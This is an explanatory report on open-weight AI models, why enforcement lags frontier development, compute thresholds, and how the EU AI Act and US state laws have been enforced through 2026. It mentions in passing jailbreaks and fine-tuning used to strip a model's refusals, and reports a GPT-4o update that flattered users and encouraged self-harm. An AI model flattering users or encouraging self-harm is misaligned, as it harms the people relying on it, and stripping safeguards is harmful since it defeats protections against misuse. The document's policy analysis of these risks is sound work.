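# Enforcing rules on frontier AI developers, and the dispute over releasing model weights

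## What releasing a model's weights means

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training and uses to produce its output. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use the model only by sending requests over the internet to the developer's service. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's main GPT models are closed.

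The difference matters for law because governments have begun to regulate the companies that build frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time. An order to repair or withdraw a model works only if the company can still carry it out. A company can repair or withdraw a closed model within hours if necessary, but it cannot do the same to copies of the weights that other people already hold.

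### Weights, code and data

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, divides a model into three parts: the architecture (the plan of the calculation), the learned parameters, which include the weights, and the code that runs the model. To answer a question, a language model converts the words into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights over many rounds, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training sets the weights, typically starting from random values. A program adjusts them repeatedly, over trillions of fragments of text, to improve the predictions. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the software analysts at RedMonk, reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, while IBM's Granite models have 30 billion or fewer.

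People often call any downloadable model "open source", but the Open Source Initiative uses the term more strictly. It published its definition for AI on 28 October 2024, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025). Under this definition, everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the parameters and the complete code for training and running the system. It must also describe the training data in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system", but need not release the data.

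Few well-known models come close to meeting the definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with it, and none included the data description it requires. Projects that publish weights, data and code together tend to come from research groups. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, names Pythia from EleutherAI and OLMo from the institute Ai2, and places Nvidia's Nemotron models in between, since Nvidia publishes much but not all of their training data.

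Someone who has only a model's weights cannot rebuild the model from scratch or check what went into it, which hinders scientific research and auditing. Withholding the code and data does little to control the model, however, because anyone with the weights and a program to run them can use and alter it. The term "open-weight" therefore covers any model with public weights, whether or not its code and data are also public.

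Most weights come with a licence. Some developers use standard permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which allow nearly everything, while others write their own. Moonshot requires companies that sell access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement once their revenue exceeds $20 million, and the Chinese company Z.ai requires a security review for GLM-5.3 when revenue exceeds $10 billion. Lambert points out that courts have hardly tested such terms, and RedMonk adds that it is unsettled whether copyright applies to weights.

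### From fully closed to fully open

Between a model that never leaves the building and one that anybody can rebuild there are several steps. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access:

1. Fully closed: only the developer's own staff use the model.
2. Gradual or staged: a few testers or defenders get access first, and the developer widens the circle as evidence of safety comes in.
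3. Hosted: the public uses the model through the developer's website or app.
4. Cloud-based or API access: customers' own software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API).
5. Downloadable: the weights are public.
6. Fully open: the weights, code and training data are all public.

Seger and colleagues (2023) observe in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that people loosely use "open source" to cover the last two levels. They regard the choice between "open" and "closed" as a false one. Shevlane introduced the term "structured access" for controlled interfaces through which a developer can set rules, monitor use and revoke access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) takes structured access as one of its starting points.

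Staged release is more a path through the levels on this list than a level of its own. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro took only twelve days to go from hosted access to released weights. It became available on Moonshot's website and API on 23 October 2026. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that day that the company promised the weights by 4 November, and they appeared on that date.

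A delay between a model's launch and the release of its weights may have nothing to do with safety. RedMonk thinks safety reviews explained most such delays early on and commercial motives now explain more of them. Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after launch, while American developers often take a hundred days or more, if they publish them at all. For staging to work as a safeguard, the developer has to do more than wait. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe it as a period of partial access in which the developer looks for unexpected uses and can still change its safeguards or release plans. A developer that has already promised a date for the weights has given up some of that freedom.

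### What a developer can do after launch

Safeguards are measures against misuse. Some are part of the model, such as a trained tendency to refuse to help with a bioweapon. Others run alongside it on the developer's servers. The table lists the main controls that Casper and colleagues discuss and what happens to each after someone downloads the model.

| Control | With a closed model | Once others hold the weights |
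|---|---|---|
| Filters | Separate software checks requests and answers and blocks harmful ones | Users can run the model without the filter |
| Monitoring | The developer can search the traffic for signs of misuse | The developer sees nothing of what happens on other people's machines |
| Identity checks and bans | The developer can ask who its customers are and close their accounts | There is no account to close |
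| Patches | The developer changes the model for everyone at once | The developer can publish a better version, but old copies go on working |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | The developer can take down its own copy and no other |
| Trained refusals | Users can try to talk the model round | Refusals come with the weights, but further training can remove them |

Two OpenAI releases illustrate the difference. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. That August it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people now download from the model-sharing site Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could post a corrected file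 and ask people to switch, but it could not stop them from using the old one.

Safeguards on closed models are less reliable than the table suggests. Carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, can get past the safeguards of both open and closed models. Some developers also let customers train a closed model further through the API, and researchers have used this to break its safeguards. The developer of a closed model can still notice these attacks and respond to them.

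Some users of open-weight models are still supervised. Kimi K3 is too large to run practically at home, and many people who want a model of that size will rent it from a hosting company, which can filter requests and ban customers much as a closed developer does. Customers can use Amazon's open-weight model Ergo on the company's cloud service or download the weights and run them on their own hardware (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Small models are much easier to run privately. On Hugging Face, models with under a billion parameters make up 83% of all downloads of models of known size, and those above 100 billion only 1%, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. A regulator can therefore use hosting companies to exert some control over the largest models, as long as users do not move to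 a host with laxer rules or buy the hardware themselves.

Licences give developers only limited control over released weights. In its terms for the first three generations of Gemma, a family of open-weight models, Google reserved a right to restrict use remotely. That gave it a legal claim against users who ignored the terms, but no way to disable a copy on someone else's computer. Google has since adopted the permissive Apache licence for Gemma 4.

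Responsibility also becomes harder to trace. Other developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Several developers in different countries may have modified Qwen in turn before it became part of a harmful product, and an authority must work out whose change caused the harm before holding anyone responsible.

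A developer therefore has to build any safeguards into an open-weight model before publishing the weights. For instance, it can leave dangerous material out of the training data, or train the model in ways meant to make its refusals harder to remove. Tamper resistance is how well a model's safeguards withstand attempts to remove them by someone who has the weights.

### Post-training, fine-tuning and distillation

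After the first, most expensive round of training produces a base model, the developer trains it further. This post-training shapes both the model's skills and its behaviour, including its refusals. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 post-trained with substantially more computing power. The score on the company's internal test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

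Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and it costs far less than the original training. An insurer that wants letters in its house style could download Ergo, train it on a few thousand past letters, and keep both the letters and the resulting model on its own machines. Amazon (2026) says customers have asked for this freedom, and presents customisation with a customer's own data as a main attraction of open weights. Fine-tuning on other examples can teach a model to stop refusing requests. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose.

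In distillation, a developer has a stronger model answer a very large number of questions, perhaps millions, and trains a weaker model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models. For example, Google distilled Gemma from its closed Gemini, and Anthropic distilled its small Haiku model from the larger Opus. The method needs only answers, so a paying customer can attempt it on a closed model without access to the weights. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid rivals from doing this.

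### Who publishes weights in late 2026

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads, and the other main publishers are Z.ai (GLM-5.3), DeepSeek (the V4 series) and Alibaba (Qwen3.8). The capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's ability, is now measured in months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models.

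In the United States, Amazon took the lead among open-weight developers when it released Ergo on 1 December 2026. Thinking Machines Lab publishes the Inkling models, Meta has released the weights of a version of Muse Spark, and OpenAI, Google and IBM publish smaller models. Nvidia is among the most prolific publishers anywhere, but in Amazon's own tests on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, its Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 3.7% of the tasks, against 74.2% for Ergo and 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Citing a Hugging Face survey, 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters that appeared in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. In Europe the main publisher is Mistral, which released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

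Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed. Anthropic declined to offer one model, Mythos, to the general public even as a service, because it feared attackers would use it to find and exploit software flaws. Many companies mix open and closed approaches. Alibaba put the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 under the Apache licence and the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under one that restricts commercial use. Of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks, 51% are open in some way.

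### Two questions

Moonshot published a model's weights twelve days after opening a service that ran on it, while legislatures and courts take years to act. Lawmakers have tried to specify in advance which models deserve attention. One method is a compute threshold, which applies a law to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act has a category for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and treats the most capable of them as posing systemic risk. Governments have also set up bodies to test frontier models, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Despite these measures, rules still reach developers long after the models they concern.

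The other question is whether developers should publish frontier weights at all, since no later ruling can undo the release. Much of the dispute is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. The OECD, in *AI openness*, recommends judging a release's marginal risk against closed models and ordinary search engines, and warns that the baseline for comparison can gradually rise with each new release.

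## Theories of why enforcement trails development

The best-known explanation of why law lags behind technology is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a government can easily change a technology's course early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify trying. By the time the harms are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the early years of the motor car, whose members thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. People could see the dust and do something about it, but nobody could have predicted the later effects of mass car ownership confidently enough to act on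 them.

Collingridge doubted that forecasts would improve much, so he advised governments to favour choices they could easily reverse and to keep alternatives available. Publishing a frontier model's weights goes against the first piece of advice, because nobody can take them back. It arguably helps with the second, because users depend less on a few suppliers.

A related theory, known as the "pacing problem", is that technology changes faster than the law can adapt. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, set it out in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. He argued that lawmakers wrote many laws on the assumption that technology would stay roughly the same, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adapt. The EU's AI Act is an example of a law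 whose subject changed while it was being drafted. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators settled those rules only at the end of 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared.

Quicker procedures would ease Marchant's pacing problem, in which laws arrive late even when everyone agrees on the harms. They would not resolve Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators would still not know what to forbid without better evidence.

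### Causes specific to frontier AI

The most obvious explanation is that legislation is slow. A bill needs committees, votes and a signature, and developers may replace the models that prompted it several times before it passes. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. Legal Dive reported that the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, responded that developers now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers, and that he blamed Congress's "continuing paralysis" over technology. If slow lawmaking were the main cause of the delay, most of the delay would come before a law took effect, and agencies would act promptly once they had their powers. The first cases would also rely on older, broader laws, such as consumer protection laws.

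Developers also know far more about their models than regulators do. One example is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published its figures only in November 2026, although they went back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, wrote that the decision "took some consideration" because competitors would see more clearly where OpenAI stood. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that companies rarely share such data, and published Anthropic's own curve. Outside testing only partly makes up for this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research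 are becoming harder to measure. If a lack of information delayed regulators, they would open most cases after an accident, a leak or a company's own announcement, and few after their own discoveries. Disclosure duties would then shorten the delay more than higher fines would.

Regulators need people who can judge whether the tests in a safety report were any good, but AI companies pay such people far more than governments do. If a shortage of staff delays enforcement, legal powers would go unused for some time after they take effect. An agency would issue guidance and send questions before it ran its own tests, and agencies with more engineers would open cases sooner than others with the same powers.

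Some developers are beyond the reach of the authorities that want to regulate them. SB 1047 would have applied to any company doing business in California that met its other conditions, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. A state can enforce such a rule against a foreign company that has customers, offices or money there. A foreign developer that only posts free weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, may have little that the state can seize or suspend. Authorities would therefore probably act faster against domestic developers than against foreign ones for the same conduct. With open-weight models from abroad, they would tend to turn to hosting companies and business users closer to home.

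Governments that regulate AI companies also compete to host them. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He said this gave the state a responsibility to regulate them, but he also warned against holding back innovation, so the message is only weak evidence that fear of losing companies led to the veto. The evidence would be stronger if the countries with the most AI companies wrote the narrowest laws, or postponed them, and their politicians cited foreign rivals as the reason. Companies face similar pressure from one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement among them that progress might soon have to slow, although none could slow down alone without losing ground.

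Finally, a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, while many legal duties begin only when a product reaches the market. Internal use also has effects. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic was producing 80% of its code with Claude Code, and OpenAI had used its model Sol to cut the cost of serving its models by 20%. If this gap between use and release explained much of the delay in enforcement, some serious incidents would involve models that no authority knew existed. Measuring the delay from a model's release would also understate it, and even very fast action after release would come too late.

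Several of these causes can operate at once, and they can be hard to tell apart from outside. If no case was brought, there may have been no law, nobody in government may have known of the problem, or nobody may have had time to pursue it. Dates can help identify the cause. A long wait before a law takes effect suggests that the legislature caused the delay, and a long wait between a model's launch and a regulator's first question suggests that the regulator lacked information. If the regulator knew of a problem and did nothing for months, a staff shortage or politics is the more likely explanation.

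### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most capable models need a test that companies can apply before training is finished, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. They usually choose a compute threshold, which is based on the number of calculations used in training. One calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, is one FLOP. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

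Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold without a new law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both laws count later training toward the threshold as well as the initial training.

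A threshold of this kind has practical advantages. A company can calculate its total in advance, an inspector can compare the figure with records of chips and electricity, and a small firm can see at once that it is exempt.

A computation threshold stays fixed while the relation between computation and ability changes. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models begin to exceed the threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which led the field in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a model of that ability is now far from the frontier. Meanwhile, better methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, so a model that would have worried lawmakers can fall below the threshold. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks that such efficiency gains, rather than the quantity of computing, account for a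 very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

Post-training causes the same difficulty. Suppose a company builds the base model in the calculation above and makes two products from it. It gives model A a modest amount of post-training and model B ten times as much, mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

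| Computation (FLOP) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base model | 9.00 × 10²⁴ | 9.00 × 10²⁴ |
| Post-training | 0.05 × 10²⁴ | 0.50 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | 9.05 × 10²⁴ | 9.50 × 10²⁴ |
| Above the EU threshold? | No | No |

The total rises by 5%. Model B may still solve problems in mathematics, programming or hacking that model A cannot, though neither model crosses the threshold. B may improve further if it generates a longer chain of reasoning before each answer. A training threshold does not count this computation, because it happens while people use the model.

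OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 resemble this pair. They had almost equal pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation either model used. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with more post-training, is an open-weight example.

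In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how quickly open-weight reasoning models improve when their base models are equally good at predicting text. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If this estimate is right, about half of recent progress would have happened without better base models. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

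The timing of the wider speed-up fits this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress quickened on three of its four measures at about the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. Because these two changes came together, the data cannot show how much each contributed. The exception was a test that gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not been training models for those conditions.

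In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025), Caputo warned that governments were writing frontier AI laws on the assumption that more capable models would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning. He also thought that pretraining might be reaching its limits, but that has not held up.

### How fast pretraining is improving

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's data, which cover thirteen models and a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. METR published its analysis two days later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results, with a bend in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast.

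The unit is log-perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain. If METR used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI was catching up, in which case the steep slope will not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model that appeared around the time of the bend as the result of two years of research coming together. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open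 AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of capability show no matching bend. METR's researchers tentatively explain the mismatch by suggesting that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

The steep part of the curve covers less than a year at one company, so it is poor evidence about 2027 or the whole industry, but the pretraining gains are real. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's base models barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when nearly all progress came from post-training. They then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2, and an unreleased internal model is better still. A regulator who had concluded in 2025 that only post-training mattered would have been out of date within months, and would have had no public data to correct the mistake until November.

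### Slowing development instead

Most proposals for solving Marchant's pacing problem, in which technology develops faster than the law, try to speed up the law. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, proposed being able to slow down the technology. Willison counted 1,324 signatories a few days later. They included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence.

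The letter opens by warning that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Nobody can say exactly how much this would accelerate progress. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not call for an immediate pause. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as a request for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter's request.

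The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies consider the speed of development itself dangerous and do not expect competition to slow it. It does not measure how far oversight has fallen behind.

In a November article, Pachocki tried to supply one of the missing tools. As Kaplan summarises the idea, companies would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Like compute thresholds, pretraining loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the wait to find better ways to train. If Ivanov's estimate applied to the whole industry,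 a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

Open weights complicate any such agreement because companies outside it could keep post-training base models that are already public, and no signatory could recall those models.

### The case against early rules

Some critics accept that the law lags behind AI development but still think early rules do more harm than good. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is the most prominent example. The bill would have covered models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, along with modified versions on which another company had spent $10 million. It would also have created a state board to oversee the development of these models.

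Newsom objected that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to a large model even when it was doing something trivial, without considering whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He was describing the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, in which a government acts before it knows enough and so regulates the wrong thing.

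Newsom's point about small models looks stronger now that post-training can add so much capability, but it is less convincing as an argument for a veto. The possible danger of small models is a reason to add other tests, but it does not show that the largest models need no rules. Regulating by use also helps little with published weights, since nobody can see what most users do with them. Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but relies mainly on disclosure. That narrower law fits his complaint fairly well, because published safety plans and incident reports provide evidence of the kind he said was missing.

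Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, dispute the more basic assumption that the speed of model development is what matters. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace at which people and organisations change will determine how fast it affects society. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that in fields where mistakes endanger people, AI spreads far more slowly than it advances.

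On this view, a law that comes two years after a model may still precede most of the model's effects. The three authors agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they think society's resilience to harm is the most neglected defence. They also doubt that AI is close to automating AI research. They write that progress has been rapid on tasks with easily checked answers, but when they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

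The argument works best for uses that pass through institutions. A hospital has to buy a system, test it and train its staff, and each step gives regulators time. A criminal who downloads a model to look for software flaws skips these steps, but the organisations that must repair those flaws do not, and their slowness adds to the danger. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want more effort to go into defences that work regardless of who holds the weights.

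## The record of enforcement, 2024 to 2026

The timeline of the EU's AI Act is now long enough to check whether most of the delay in enforcement comes from slow lawmaking or from a shortage of staff and information.

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Commission could not impose fines or use its other enforcement powers on these companies until 2 August 2026, according to *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu.

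The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on Monday 24 August 2026. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI). In an interview that Euractiv published on Wednesday 26 August, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time "this week", which is consistent with Mätzler's date.

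| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and negotiation | 21 April 2021 to 1 August 2024 | 1,198 |
| Law in force, no duties for model providers | 1 August 2024 to 2 August 2025 | 366 |
| Duties, but no enforcement powers | 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2026 | 365 |
| Powers, but no formal request | 2 August 2026 to 24 August 2026 | 22 |

The AI Office was responsible for about 1% of the 1,951 days between the proposal and the first request. On these figures, the legislature caused nearly all of the delay.

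However, slow deliberation explains less of the delay than the first row suggests, because negotiators agreed on the rules for general-purpose models only in December 2023. About three quarters of the delay since then consists of the two waiting years, which legislators included so that companies could prepare and the Commission could write guidance.

### A year of duties without powers

Companies had obligations during the second waiting year, including notification and risk assessment for the most advanced models, as the European Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Most of these companies signed a code of practice that sets out one way to meet the obligations. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most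 prominent company that refused.

The AI Office could ask questions that year but could not insist on answers. A rough idea of how well this worked comes from the duty of every provider to publish a summary of its training data, on a form that the Commission supplies. Euractiv found that many companies published only sketchy summaries or none. When its powers took effect, the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen said it had chosen those that had not published the summary or had not answered informal questions.

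A year after the duty began, a sizeable group of companies was behind on what is mostly paperwork. Some may have had an excuse, since models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The episode is little evidence of whether companies are meeting the safety duties, which apply to far fewer companies and are much harder to check from outside.

### What the AI Office may do

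The Office's powers escalate from asking questions to taking a model off the market.

The European Commission begins enforcement by requesting documents. *Article 91* of the AI Act allows it to demand the technical documentation that providers must keep, the risk assessments required for the most capable models, and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The Act excuses some open-source models from part of the documentation, but not those with systemic risk. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company may reply through its lawyers but stays responsible for what they write. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request will first get a second one, and faces a fine only if it ignores that too.

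If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the Office test the model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from its scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts to do the testing and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

Under Article 93 the Commission can then tell a company to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Office may talk to the company first. If the company offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, which Christoph compares to how it settles competition cases. For an open-weight model, a withdrawal order might lead European hosting companies to delete their copies, but it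 would not remove privately held copies.

Finally, the Commission can fine companies. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. The same maximum applies whether a company breaches the Act's main duties, ignores a request or refuses access. Christoph gives a ceiling of 1% for the last two, but the article contains no such lower ceiling. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

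A company that contests every step could probably delay a fine for years. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, is a precedent. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, that December. It issued the first fine under the law, €120 million against X, two years later.

### Staff, and the delays in member states

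So far, the AI Office has publicly used its new powers only for the first of these steps. Besides the copyright letters, it sent safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it left out companies it had been in close contact with for months. The questions cover how companies protect their models from theft by people or by an AI, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A developer of open weights could say very little about that last topic.

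Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that would use the powers had 36 staff in July. Christoph cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel in June (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026) and has since hired Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser.

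The Office sent its letters in twenty-two days, which is faster than one would expect if it had too few people to use its powers. But letters take little staff time. Reading the replies of more than 30 companies takes longer, and testing a frontier model takes specialists whom the companies also want to hire. If a staff shortage is going to hold the Office back, the delay will come between the replies and the first evaluation. In ordinary compliance cases, Article 92 requires the Office to ask questions before it runs tests, so the fact that it did so is not evidence for or against a shortage.

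The member states are late. Each had to name its national authorities and a single contact point by 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27 by March 2026. In August 2026, the Commission was still reminding governments to designate their authorities properly and give them enough resources (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

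Only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so a missing national authority does not delay its requests to frontier developers such as OpenAI. National authorities mainly police particular uses of AI, such as systems that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. The EU has postponed its strictest rules for these uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, as 高 (2026) notes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

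### Three American state laws

California moved faster than the EU. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect three months later, on 1 January 2026. The EU's model providers had a year before their duties began and another year before anyone could enforce them. Developers that exceed SB 53's thresholds for both computation and revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, and send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million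 per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They too will have to publish safety frameworks, but New York gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million.

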